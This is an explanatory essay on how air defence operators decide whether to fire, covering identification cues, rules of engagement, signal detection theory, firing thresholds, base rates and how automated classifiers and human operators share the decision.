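# Deciding whether to fire: human operators, automated air defence and the two kinds of error

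## The decision to fire and the two ways it can go wrong

Air defence means finding aircraft, missiles and drones that threaten a ship, a base or a city and stopping them before they do damage. It needs sensors (mostly radar), weapons (missiles, guns, fighter aircraft, jammers) and people who decide when to use the weapons. Those people may work in a warship's operations room, in a shelter beside a missile battery or in a headquarters hundreds of kilometres from either. Most of them never see the aircraft, only symbols on a screen, and they have to work out what each symbol represents and whether to shoot.

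A symbol on the operator's screen usually starts out representing a *contact*, an object that sensors have detected but nobody has reliably identified. An *engagement* means firing at a contact or committing the system to fire. The operator can make two kinds of error. Firing on something friendly, civilian or otherwise harmless is a *false engagement*, which soldiers call fratricide if it hits their own or allied forces. Holding fire on something that is attacking is a *missed attack*. Computers now do much of the work of classifying contacts, and some systems will fire unless a person stops them, but both errors can still happen.

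### One engagement, step by step

A radar echo alone means little, because birds, waves and weather also produce echoes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the US military's doctrine for air defence, places tracking after detection. In tracking, a machine or an operator evaluates the echoes and turns them into a *track*, a digital record of one object that other units can share.

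Identification means giving the track a label, such as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. Positive identification uses physical evidence like a radio reply, a sighting or a known point of origin. Procedural identification depends on whether the aircraft keeps to its assigned route, height and time. An aircraft that does so counts as a friend, and one that strays may count as hostile if there is no better evidence.

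Threat assessment is separate from deciding whether an aircraft is hostile, because an enemy transport flying home is hostile but poses no danger to anyone nearby. *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents* (2019) describes a design for simulated air defence commanders. The program sorts range, speed, altitude, angle of attack and type of target into coarse classes (close, medium or far, for example), then applies if-then rules to rate the threat. The design also lists ten possible intents, from strike to reconnaissance, none of which radar measures directly.

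Then somebody needs permission to fire. *Rules of engagement* are the orders that state when, and on what evidence, a force may fire. They might forbid a shot at a target beyond visual range or across a border. American commanders always keep the right and duty to defend their unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, so they need not wait for the other side to shoot first.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish two kinds of authority. Commit authority lets a unit get ready, for example by sending a fighter to intercept, and engagement authority lets it shoot. Short-range units may hold engagement authority for cruise missiles and drones, and missile batteries may hold it for ballistic missiles, but for enemy aircraft it normally stays with a sector commander or higher. This difference is reasonable because a missile has nobody aboard and leaves little time to ask permission,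 whereas an aircraft may be carrying passengers. Under centralised control, a battery must ask before it engages each track, which lowers the chance of shooting at friendly aircraft. Under decentralised control, headquarters watches and steps in only when it sees a problem, which raises the chance of hitting an attacker as soon as it comes within range.

A *weapons control status* sets the crew's default rule for firing. "Weapons free" allows fire at anything the crew has not identified as friendly, "weapons tight" only at what it has identified as hostile, and "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. The crew may therefore fire at an unknown track under "weapons free" but not under "weapons tight".

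A crew can sometimes abort a shot after firing, but has only seconds to do so. Some interceptors need the launching unit's radar to illuminate the target until impact, so the crew can make them miss by cutting the guidance, and some can be commanded to destroy themselves. A fire-and-forget missile, which homes in by itself, may not allow either, and a gun crew cannot stop a shell once it has left the barrel.

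### What each identification cue shows, and how it fails

Identification friend or foe (IFF) works by radio challenge and reply. *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), describes it as a cooperative system in which an interrogator on one platform sends the challenge and a transponder on the other answers. According to RF Cafe's *IFF Identification Friend or Foe*, a handbook reprint, airliners also use Mode 3 for air traffic control, Mode C adds altitude, and Mode 4 is the encrypted military mode. Mode 5 succeeded Mode 4 and, according to Asia Times, changes its code every few seconds instead of once a day.

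A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy. The transponder may be off, broken or loaded with the wrong code, or the aircraft may belong to an ally with older equipment. An airliner has no encrypted military mode. Its civil reply does carry an identity and an altitude, and European Security & Defence's *Identification Friend or Foe* (2022) explains that without this information a controller's tracks are just lines moving across the screen. But pilots set the unencrypted codes by hand, so they can enter a false one.

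Friendly units also report their own positions over data links, digital radio networks that give everyone a shared picture. A report that coincides with a radar track is good evidence of a friend, but the two can be hard to match. If an aircraft is flying at 250 metres a second, a report that arrives 12 seconds late puts it three kilometres from where the radar shows it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff add that units on the same network may not see the same identification, because their equipment handles the message standards differently. They advise planners to consider using fewer identification labels to reduce confusion.

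Operators can measure a contact's speed and altitude without its cooperation. These measurements can rule out some identities, since no airliner flies at 900 metres a second, but they are poor at distinguishing between the rest. An airliner cruises at around 250 metres a second, as do many cruise missiles and a fighter whose pilot is saving fuel. A contact descending towards a ship may be attacking it or approaching an airport beyond it. Small drones pose the same problem at low speeds, since many friendly ones carry no IFF and look identical to the enemy's.

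The flight path can reveal more, especially where it began. *Who Goes There*, a 1993 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body to Congress, observes that few people would dispute the identity of a fighter seen taking off from an enemy airfield. It adds that this method is limited by the surveillance aircraft's range and its ability to hold the track. The inference is also weaker if airliners share the airfield with fighters. Safe corridors can lead to both kinds of error, because a damaged friendly aircraft may stray out of one and an enemy may follow returning aircraft in. The Joint Chiefs of Staff suggest using fighter patrols to check returning formations for enemies following them. They also allow operators to extend one aircraft's identity to others flying with it, which they call "guilt by association", but they warn that this raises the risk of shooting friends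 and of sparing enemies.

A contact's radar emissions can reveal its type, because a receiver can compare them with a library of known radars. A missile seeker that has just switched on is among the most alarming cues. But a contact that emits nothing may still be hostile, since an attacker can keep its radar off. Opposing air forces also sometimes fly the same equipment, so the type may not show which side a contact is on. And a receiver may give only a bearing. If two tracks lie on that bearing, the operator may attribute the emission to the wrong one.

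The operator can radio a warning to see how the contact responds. If the pilot answers and turns away, the operator can relax somewhat. If he does neither, he may be hostile, tuned to air traffic control, or unaware that the "unidentified aircraft" in the warning is his own. Flight plans list the civil flights to expect, but a flight may be delayed or unlisted, and the operator may misread the timetable. An attacker can also fly along a scheduled route.

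Operators tend to add these cues up, which can mislead them when the cues share a cause. A civil airliner sends no encrypted reply, does not appear on the military data link and may not answer on a military frequency, all because it is civilian. An operator can mistake these for three separate signs of an enemy.

### Four outcomes and who pays for them

An online psychology exercise from Hanover College puts students in the place of a radar operator and uses the standard names for the four possible outcomes: hit, miss, false alarm and correct rejection.

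| | The contact is hostile and attacking | The contact is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Fire** | Hit. The attacker bears the main cost. The defender spends interceptors, and debris may fall on people below. | False engagement (false alarm). The people aboard bear the cost, and their families. The defender may lose its own aircraft, an ally's trust or a peace. |
| **Hold fire** | Missed attack (miss). The crew or the people in the defended area bear the cost, sometimes the operator among them. | Correct rejection. Nobody is hurt. The operator has spent time and attention. |

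The standard examples involve two American warships in the Persian Gulf. In 1987 the frigate *Stark* held fire on an Iraqi jet, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. In 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. The people in danger are innocent in both cases, according to the Hanover College exercise, but the two errors endanger different people. An operator defending his own ship is among those at risk if he wrongly holds fire, whereas an operator protecting a distant city is not.

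The table simplifies the decision in at least two ways. An operator who holds fire can usually wait ten seconds and look again, but a shot that hits cannot be undone. Fear of false engagements can also weaken a defence even when none occurs. *Who Goes There* identified the danger of fratricide as the main thing stopping commanders from using fighters and air defence missiles in the same area.

A force also cannot avoid the trade-off by refusing ever to risk a false engagement. The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets the goal of reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels, and adds that this does not mean never engaging. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say more bluntly that under a mass attack by aircraft and cruise missiles, perhaps with weapons of mass destruction, a commander may have to accept weaker identification and more friendly fire so that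 fewer attackers get through. How much of this risk to accept depends on the harm each kind of error would cause and on how likely an attack is.

### The time budget

If a ship's radar first detects an incoming missile at 27 kilometres, and the missile flies at 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, it will hit the ship in 27,000 / 300 = 90 seconds. That detection distance is realistic for a missile that skims the sea, because the curve of the Earth hides an object five metres above the water from an antenna 20 metres up until the object is about 28 kilometres away. A more powerful radar on the same mast would not change that.

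The crew has less than the full 90 seconds to decide. Suppose it wants to destroy the missile at least three kilometres out, and its interceptor averages 900 metres a second. The missile reaches the three-kilometre mark after 80 seconds and the interceptor needs a little over three seconds to get there, so the last useful launch comes just before second 77. A crew that wants time to check whether the first shot worked and fire again (*shoot-look-shoot*) has to start earlier. If checking takes five seconds, the first launch must come at about second 65.

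Everything else has to happen before that. Forming a track might take 10 seconds, checking IFF and the data link another 10, giving two radio warnings with pauses for an answer 30, and reporting to whoever holds engagement authority and hearing back 10. That adds up to 60 seconds and leaves five to think. These figures are invented for illustration, and a practised crew would do several of the steps at once, but they show why one more unanswered radio call can leave too little time for the second shot. A missile at twice the speed halves the budget to 45 seconds.

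An aircraft that radar detects 200 kilometres away, flying at 250 metres a second, would take more than 13 minutes to arrive. Time pressure therefore varies between contacts, and an argument for acting quickly that holds for a sea-skimming missile may not hold for an unidentified aircraft at altitude.

### How much the machine does

Handing steps to a computer saves seconds, and the usual terms for doing so describe the person's remaining role. With a *human in the loop*, the system does not fire unless a person authorises it. With a *human on the loop*, it fires unless a person stops it in time. Under *full autonomy*, the system, once switched on, chooses targets and fires without anyone able to intervene. So if the operator is confused or busy and does nothing, an in-the-loop system holds fire, while an on-the-loop system shoots.

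The Department of Defense uses different terms. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. Autonomous weapons include "operator-supervised" ones, which a person can override. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, roughly equates in-the-loop with semi-autonomous and on-the-loop with operator-supervised, and warns that people routinely confuse the terms. The label also depends on how a force uses the machine. Anduril, an American arms company, marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each target.

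NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes revised US targeting doctrine that sets out an expected shift from humans initiating actions to "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Automated classification differs from automated firing, though arguments about autonomy often confuse the two. Under the Department of Defense definitions, a weapon that finds, tracks, identifies and ranks targets by itself, and even times the shot, is still semi-autonomous if an operator decides which targets to engage. Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, and Patriot, the US Army's missile system, can both label tracks automatically, whatever operating mode the crew has chosen for firing. An operator who approves every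 shot may therefore still be relying on a machine's label. The Joint Chiefs of Staff value automatic classification for its speed in a crowded sky, but list friendly fire, engagement of civilians and accidental protection for the enemy as risks.

People vary in how much weight they give that label. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on its lack of output, more than its accuracy warrants. An operator with this bias may fire because the screen shows "hostile", or ignore a real attacker because no alarm has sounded.

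*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's output more often than its accuracy warrants. An operator with this tendency may dismiss a correct warning after seeing a few false ones, or overrule a correct "friendly" label and shoot.

Either tendency can therefore produce either error. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) argue in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* that the first tendency develops as people trust a system more with each uneventful use, until they hand it responsibility and turn their attention elsewhere. They expect successful systems to push the human into a supervisory role and eventually into being a "killswitch operator". The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment on operators, but it cites the Patriot missile fratricides in Iraq as cases where trust in the system played a part.

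## How much evidence should be enough to fire

An operator can rarely be certain what a contact is, so he needs a level of evidence at which he will fire. Signal detection theory is the standard way to work out where to set that level. *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) began with an observer who receives a varying voltage and has to decide whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. *The human use of information* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) applied the theory to human vision.

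The theory also applies to things an operator can see clearly. *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, by O'Brien and Feldman, gives the example of a fighter pilot judging whether a distant object is a hostile aircraft. His answer depends partly on how willing he is to risk a false alarm. The paper also describes a 1971 experiment by Kubovy, Rapoport and Tversky in which people had to judge whether a given height belonged to a man or a woman. A height of 5 feet 6 inches is easy to read, but many men and women are that tall. The subjects were about as accurate as the overlap between the two groups would predict. An operator watching a radar track at 250 metres a second has the same problem, because he knows the object's speed but still has to judge what it is.

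### Sensitivity and threshold

Suppose an operator could combine everything he knows about a contact (its speed, its course, its origin, its silence on the radio) into one score, which is higher the more the contact looks like an attacker. Scores would vary among harmless contacts, because some stray off course or fail to answer, and they would vary among attackers too. In the handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy makes the usual assumption that each group's scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve and that both curves have the same spread.

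If the harmless contacts average zero, and the unit is one standard deviation, then the attackers' average is the *sensitivity*, d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = (attackers' mean score − harmless contacts' mean score) / standard deviation

The evidence is worthless at d′ = 0, because the two curves coincide, while at d′ = 4 they barely overlap. In *Applications of Two-Parameter Decision Theories in Psychology*, a 1978 report for the US Office of Naval Research, Galanter uses d′ = 2 as his example. At that value, a score in the middle could easily have come from either group.

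The *threshold*, c, is the score above which the operator fires. The *hit rate* is the share of attackers that score above it, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless contacts that do. (A hit here means deciding to fire at an attacker, whether or not the interceptor then strikes it.) If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve lying below x, then:

hit rate = 1 − Φ(c − d′)

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(c)

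With d′ = 2 and the threshold halfway between the averages, at c = 1, the operator fires on 84% of attackers and 16% of harmless contacts. If he lowers the threshold to 0, he fires on 98% of attackers and 50% of harmless contacts. If he raises it to 2, he fires on 50% of attackers and 2% of harmless contacts. The two rates always rise and fall together. Plotting one against the other for every possible threshold gives the *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC curve.

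Galanter reports experiments in which he and Holman moved listeners along such a curve by changing only the payoffs. When a correct "yes" earned a lot and a false alarm carried a small penalty, listeners said "yes" more often and so had more hits and more false alarms, although the sound they were listening for was the same. A crew's record against attackers is therefore weak evidence of its skill unless we also know how often it fires on harmless contacts, since a crew that shoots at everything has a perfect hit rate.

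### From costs to a firing rule

Let P be the probability, given all the evidence so far, that a contact is hostile and attacking. Let C_FE be the cost of a false engagement and C_MA the cost of a missed attack. An operator who fires loses (1 − P) × C_FE on average, and one who holds fire loses P × C_MA. Firing is therefore better when P × C_MA > (1 − P) × C_FE, which rearranges to:

P > C_FE / (C_FE + C_MA)

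If the two errors are equally bad, the operator should fire once an attack is more likely than not. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false engagement, he should fire once the probability of an attack passes 1/11, or about 9%. If a false engagement is ten times as bad, he should wait until it passes 10/11, or about 91%.

Strictly, each cost in Landy's derivation is how much worse it is to be wrong than right, with one cost for a harmless contact and another for a real threat. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives a medical example in which an undetected disease has a cost of 95 units and a disease that doctors detect and treat has a cost of 15. Treating a healthy patient has a cost of 5, and leaving him alone has none. The rule therefore uses 80 (95 minus 15) and 5 (5 minus 0), so doctors should treat when the risk exceeds 5/85, or about 6%.

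In air defence, the largest correction of this kind comes from interceptors that miss. If a shot at an attacker succeeds with probability q, firing at a real attacker reduces the expected loss by only q × C_MA, and the operator should fire when P exceeds C_FE / (C_FE + q × C_MA). If the two errors are equally serious and the interceptor hits half the time, the required probability rises from 50% to 67%. The operator should therefore have more evidence before firing a less reliable weapon at a doubtful contact.

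P depends on two things: the evidence about this contact, and the *base rate*, p, which is the share of contacts in that place and period that are hostile. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence would be from an attacker than from a harmless contact. Multiplying it by the odds of hostility before the evidence, p/(1 − p), gives the odds afterwards, by Bayes' rule. The operator should therefore fire when the likelihood ratio exceeds:

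β = [(1 − p)/p] × [C_FE/C_MA]

On the scale of scores, with normal curves of equal spread, this becomes:

c = d′/2 + (ln β)/d′

Landy points out that the two parts of β can have opposite effects on how much evidence to require. An airport baggage screener should demand strong evidence because bombs are rare, but accept weak evidence because missing one would be a disaster. A peacetime air defence operator faces the same conflict but has much less reason to accept weak evidence, because a false alarm may kill everyone aboard the aircraft, while a screener's leads to a search and an annoyed passenger.

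The case for acting on weak evidence becomes stronger again when a mistaken action would do less harm than mistaken firing. Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory* describes a wartime radar operator whose false alarm sends fighters up for nothing, wasting fuel and tiring the pilots. If a needless take-off does 1 unit of harm and an unopposed raid does 100, he should send them up when the probability of a raid reaches about 1%. The threshold for treating a contact as hostile therefore depends on the action being considered. A 5% chance of attack can justify sending fighters to look but be far too low to justify firing a missile.

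The evidence is mixed on whether people set their thresholds well. Tanner and Swets found that observers tended towards the behaviour that maximises expected gain, but Landy cites evidence that people choose badly when one of the two possibilities is rare.

### What the rule recommends

The table applies the formulas to four invented situations, ignoring for now the chance that an interceptor misses.

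| d′ | Base rate | Cost of a missed attack relative to a false engagement | β | Best threshold (c) | Attackers fired on | Harmless contacts fired on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1 | 99 | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 1% | 10 | 9.9 | 2.15 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 4 | 1% | 1 | 99 | 3.15 | 80% | 0.08% |

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 contacts are attackers, d′ is 2, and the two kinds of error are equally bad. With the operator's best threshold, he fires on 97 attackers and 48 harmless contacts. He misses 903 attackers, but firing more readily would be worse. With the halfway threshold, he would fire on 841 attackers and about 15,700 harmless contacts. Even the best threshold leaves 951 errors, compared with 1,000 if he never fired, so evidence with a d′ of 2 is hardly worth having when attackers are this rare and the errors are equally bad.

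If missing an attack is ten times as bad as firing on a harmless contact, the operator should fire on 442 attackers and nearly 1,600 harmless contacts, or between three and four harmless contacts for every attacker. Many people would find that unacceptable, and those who do probably don't believe a missed attack is ten times as bad, at least when the harmless contacts have people aboard.

When half of all contacts are hostile, the operator should require much less evidence before firing, even though he is no better at telling attackers from harmless contacts. At this lower threshold, he would fire on 84% of attackers and 16% of harmless contacts.

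The last row differs because the evidence is better. He now fires on 803 of the 1,000 attackers. False engagements rise from 48 to 81, because at the best threshold nearly all of the improvement goes to stopping attackers. With the threshold at 3.5 instead, he would fire on 691 attackers and 23 harmless contacts, making fewer errors of both kinds than with d′ = 2. Moving the threshold without better evidence would only exchange one kind of error for the other.

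Better evidence is hard to get, though. Independent sources of equal quality raise d′ in proportion to the square root of their number. O'Brien and Feldman used this in a simulated control task with four gauges, each with a d′ of about 0.65, which together gave 1.3. To go from 2 to 4, an operator would need three more sources, each as informative as all the evidence he already has and independent of the rest. Cues that share a cause, like an airliner's silence on military channels, raise d′ by much less.

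The very small percentages are also less reliable than the direction of the results in the table. A false-alarm rate of 0.05% depends on the far tail of the normal curve, where there is little data. Suppose one harmless contact in a thousand does something odd, such as diving towards the ship with a failed radio, and scores above any sensible threshold. That adds about 99 false engagements per 100,000 contacts, more than the 97 attackers the operator fires on in the first row.

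### The option to wait

So far the operator has had to choose between firing and holding fire, but often he can also wait and look again. Suppose half of the contacts are hostile and each error counts as a loss of 100. If he fires at once, his average loss is 50, even with an interceptor that never misses. If he decides to hold fire for good, his average loss is also 50.

Now suppose he waits until d′ reaches 2 and then uses the halfway threshold. The attacker has come closer, so his chance of intercepting it is only 0.7. He loses 7.9 on average from firing on harmless contacts, another 7.9 from failing to recognise attackers, and 12.6 from recognising attackers but failing to stop them. The total is about 28.5, well below 50. Waiting is better as long as the chance of interception stays above about 0.19.

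That last figure applies only if he leaves the threshold unchanged. As shown above, a lower chance of interception calls for more evidence. If he raised the threshold accordingly, he would lose about 46 at an interception chance of 0.19, so waiting would still be slightly better than acting blind.

Waiting looks very attractive with these numbers because the operator starts out knowing nothing. Suppose he is already 90% sure of an attack and his interceptor is certain to work if he fires now. Firing then has an expected loss of 10. Waiting for the same extra evidence, with a 70% chance of interception afterwards, has an expected loss of about 33 even with the best threshold. Waiting would be worth it only if the chance of interception stayed above about 97%. So the case for another look is strongest when the operator is in real doubt and waiting barely reduces his chance of interception,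 as with a distant aircraft at altitude, and weakest when he is nearly sure and about to lose the chance to intercept.

Waiting can also leave the operator no time for a second shot. In the earlier example of a sea-skimming missile, a crew that had not fired by about second 65 could no longer check the result and fire again. If each shot independently has a 0.7 chance of stopping the missile, two shots have a 0.91 chance. In this example, it is better to decide earlier, on weaker evidence. With even odds of an attack and equal losses from the two errors, a crew that decides at second 65 with a d′ of 1.5 loses about 26 on average, while one that waits until second 77 and reaches a d′ of 2 loses 28.5.

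*Deferred decision in human signal detection* (Swets and Birdsall, 1967) explains how an ideal observer would decide when to stop looking. He sets a threshold for "yes" and another for "no", and keeps looking while the evidence lies between them. The thresholds stay nearly constant until the deadline is near, then quickly converge, so that on the last look even slight evidence settles the answer. For an air defence operator, they meet at the value of β set by the base rate and how harmful each kind of error would be. Running out of time is therefore not in itself a reason to fire. If β is high and the evidence is still weak at the deadline, the operator should hold fire.

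The base rate also affects how long each answer takes. An observer who thinks a signal is likely should need fewer looks to say "yes" than to say "no", and one who thinks it is unlikely should need more.

Swets and Birdsall tested how people accumulate evidence by having six high-school students listen for a faint tone in noise. Three had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", and the other three had learned to rate how likely the tone was on a four-step scale. When all of them had to listen six times, the yes-or-no group's average d′ rose from 1.19 to 2.34 and the rating group's from 1.07 to 2.92. In another part of the experiment, the students could stop when they liked. They lost one point for each extra time they listened, gained 30 for a correct answer and lost 30 for a wrong one. When the tone was present half the time, both groups reached a d′ of about 2.8, but the yes-or-no group needed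 to listen 4.1 times on average and the rating group 3.2.

Swets and Birdsall's explanation is that a yes-or-no answer doesn't record how strong the evidence was. If that is right, a commander can make better use of the next piece of evidence when an operator reports "possibly hostile, about 60%" than when the operator reports "hostile". An experiment on six students playing for about a dollar a session is weak support for a rule about missile crews, although Swets and Birdsall say they repeated it and found the same difference.

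The students also had an advantage that operators often lack, because the noise in each of their observations was independent. Ten radar sweeps of an aircraft on a steady course provide little more information than one, and ten unanswered calls on the wrong frequency provide no more than one. *Psychophysical Models for Signal Detection with Time Varying Uncertainty* (Gai, 1975) develops models for correlated observations and for signals that become easier or harder to detect over time. A crew deciding whether to wait should ask what it expects to learn in the next ten seconds, because waiting increases d′ only if it brings new information.

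### Base rates that nobody knows

The firing rule depends on the base rate, the share of contacts that are hostile, and an operator seldom has a good estimate of it. Suppose the evidence about a contact is 50 times more probable if the contact is an attacker than if it is a harmless aircraft. If one contact in ten is hostile, P is 85%. If one in a hundred is, P is 34%, and if one in a thousand is, P is 5%. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the operator should fire in the first case and hold in the other two, even though the evidence is the same.

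Counting past contacts helps only if the past resembles the present. A year of peacetime traffic is a poor guide to the first hour of a war, and data from that hour are of little use in the week after a ceasefire. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) use probabilities of this kind to calculate how much a human operator contributes to an outcome, and they advise caution with their results when those probabilities change over time.

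The operator also has to decide which contacts to count. All aircraft in the region, all aircraft heading for the ship, and all aircraft heading for the ship without answering the radio will have different base rates. He could use any of these groups, but he must not use the same fact twice. If he starts from the base rate for aircraft heading for the ship, the contact's heading is no longer new evidence.

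Small errors in p do little harm, but large ones can do a lot. With a d′ of 2, half of contacts hostile and a loss of 100 for each error, the best threshold gives an average loss of 15.9 per contact, and a β that is wrong by a factor of two raises this to 17.3. If an operator keeps the threshold that suited a 1% base rate after half of contacts have become hostile, the average loss is about 45, nearly as much as if he never fired. If he keeps the threshold that suited half of contacts being hostile when only 1% are, about 95 of every 100 contacts he fires on will be harmless. Commanders should therefore worry more about noticing that a situation has changed than about estimating p precisely.

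### An enemy who imitates harmless traffic

The theory's distributions come from laboratory noise, but an attacker, unlike noise, has reason to deceive the defender. If he flies along a civil route, the attackers' average score moves towards that of the harmless contacts.

Suppose the enemy's imitation of airliners cuts d′ from 2 to 1 when half of the contacts are hostile. If the operator leaves his threshold at 1, he now fires on only 50% of attackers instead of 84%. If he lowers it to the new halfway point, 0.5, he fires on 69% of attackers, but he also fires on 31% of harmless contacts instead of 16%, which puts passengers on real airliners at greater risk.

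The operator's best reply is to rely more on cues that are hard or risky to fake. An attacker can easily send a false civil code. Flying at an airliner's speed and height is riskier, because he gives up surprise and some of his chance of getting through. A take-off that the defender has watched is even harder to fake. If the enemy has also learned from past attacks, an estimate of d′ based on them is likely to be too high.

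### Costs on different scales

The rule requires a number for C_FE and a number for C_MA in the same unit, although the harms range from passengers' deaths to a broken alliance. A commander who counted only deaths, using the figures from the Persian Gulf of 290 people in the airliner and 37 on the *Stark*, would need to be 290/327, or 89%, sure that the contact is hostile before firing. Those figures don't fit every case, since a missile attack can sink a ship with everyone aboard, and a harmless contact may be a drone with nobody in it. C_FE has to be an average over whatever the contact might be if it isn't hostile, so a possible airliner should raise the threshold much more than a possible friendly drone.

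People who set thresholds often avoid stating such ratios. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, writes that medical decision makers are often unable or reluctant to reveal how they weigh benefits against harms, or are unaware of it. But any choice of threshold implies a ratio. A commander who demands 90% certainty is treating a false engagement as nine times as bad as a missed attack. A crew that uses the halfway threshold when 1% of contacts are hostile is treating a missed attack as 99 times as bad as a false engagement. Working out the implied ratio lets a commander see what he has accepted and object to it, though it doesn't show what the right ratio is.

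Some people think it is wrong to trade airline passengers' lives against sailors' lives at any ratio. They can still use the theory to find the most effective threshold that keeps false engagements below a fixed limit. A legal presumption that a doubtful contact is civilian works similarly.

### Unequal blame and omission bias

The harms considered so far fall on the people at risk, but an operator may also consider what will happen to him. *Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm from an action more harshly than equal or greater harm from a failure to act. The psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found in 1990 that people were reluctant to vaccinate a hypothetical child when the vaccine itself could kill, even if the disease was more likely to kill the child. An operator with the same tendency would hold fire too often.

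Suppose each error does 100 units of harm, but the operator adds another 100 to a false engagement because he expects an inquiry, and adds nothing to a missed attack. He will fire only when the probability that a contact is hostile is above 67%, instead of 50%. With d′ = 2 and half of the contacts hostile, he fires on 74% of attackers instead of 84%, and on 9% of harmless contacts instead of 16%. If he instead expects a court martial for failing to defend his ship and sympathy for an honest mistake, he adds the extra 100 to a missed attack. He then fires above 33%, on 91% of attackers and 26% of harmless contacts.

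We therefore can't predict from omission bias alone whether a real operator will lean towards firing or holding fire. Ritov and Baron's subjects were not going to catch the disease themselves, whereas an operator aboard the target may die if he does nothing. His service may also treat inaction as a failure of duty. Douer and Meyer add that the law may hold a person fully responsible even when he had too little control to prevent the harm. An operator who expects this has a reason to choose whichever error is easier to defend afterwards.

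It is also debatable how much of this is bias. Someone who believes that killing is worse than letting die can reasonably set C_FE higher, and the higher threshold that results from the rule is not a mistake. Fear of an inquiry is different, because it changes the threshold even though the harm from each error to the people in the aircraft or on the ship stays the same. A force can correct for this fear by judging operators on what they knew at the time and by investigating missed attacks as seriously as false engagements.

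### Escalation

A shot can start or widen a war even if the contact really was hostile. Let E be the expected cost of escalation after any shot. The operator should then fire only when:

P > (C_FE + E) / (C_FE + C_MA)

If both errors have a weight of 100 and E is 20, the required probability rises from 50% to 60%. If E reaches 100, the same weight as a missed attack, the operator should not fire even when he is certain. The loss of an interceptor that the crew may need for the next attack enters the formula in the same way.

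E is probably the hardest of these quantities to estimate, and it can be negative. A successful attack that kills a crew may bring retaliation that a successful defence would have avoided, and an enemy that meets no resistance may try again. An operator cannot work this out in a minute and a half, and may not know that the government is holding talks that week. This is a good reason for commanders to allow for escalation beforehand in the rules of engagement, and to change them when the political situation changes.

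## What changes when a human and a machine decide together

In most air defence systems, a machine classifies a contact before the operator does. It computes a score from the track, compares the score with a threshold that its designers or the crew chose, and displays a label. The operator then weighs the label against whatever else he knows. Signal detection theory treats the two as detectors in series, each with its own sensitivity and threshold. The operator usually sees only the label, not the score, so he cannot tell a contact whose score barely crossed the machine's threshold from one whose score far exceeded it.

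### How often an alert is right

Suppose a machine flags 90% of attackers and 5% of harmless contacts. With normal curves, that is a d′ of about 2.9. Out of 10,000 contacts, of which 1% are hostile, it flags 90 of the 100 attackers and 495 of the 9,900 harmless contacts. Only 90 of its 585 alerts are right, or 15%. That percentage is the alert's *predictive value*, the probability that a contact the machine calls hostile really is hostile:

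predictive value = (p × hit rate) / [p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate]

If half of the contacts are hostile, the same machine flags 4,500 attackers and 250 harmless contacts, and 95% of its alerts are right. Only the mix of traffic has changed, so a crew can't use the manufacturer's figures for hits and false alarms alone to judge how far to trust an alert.

Other fields have the same problem. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* explains that because collisions are so rare, even a sensitive collision alarm with a low false-alarm rate will mostly warn of collisions that were never going to happen. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, mention air traffic control systems in which well over half of the conflict alerts may be false. For half of the air defence machine's alarms to be correct when 1% of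 contacts are hostile, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.9% without it missing any more hostile contacts.

The absence of an alert is evidence too, and its value also depends on the base rate. When 1% of contacts are hostile, a contact that the machine labels harmless has about a 0.1% chance of being an attacker. When half are hostile, the chance is 9.5%. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false engagement, firing is justified when the chance of an attack is above 9.1%. When half of contacts are hostile, a crew would therefore be justified in firing on a contact the machine had cleared, even with no other evidence against it. This odd result suggests that the machine's threshold is wrong for that crew.

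### One operator, two thresholds

When the machine labels a contact, the operator should replace the base rate with the probability of an attack given that label. Douer and Meyer derive the operator's best policy this way, which gives him one threshold for flagged contacts and another for the rest.

Suppose the two kinds of error are equally bad, 1% of contacts are hostile, and the operator has his own evidence, independent of the machine's, with a d′ of 2. Working alone, he still needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to fire. An alert lowers the ratio he needs from his own evidence to 5.5, which moves his threshold on the scale of scores from 3.30 to 1.85. A "harmless" label raises the ratio to about 940 and the threshold to 4.42. Among contacts that trigger an alert, he therefore fires on 56% of the hostile ones and 3% of the harmless ones. He fires on almost none of the contacts that the machine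 labels "harmless".

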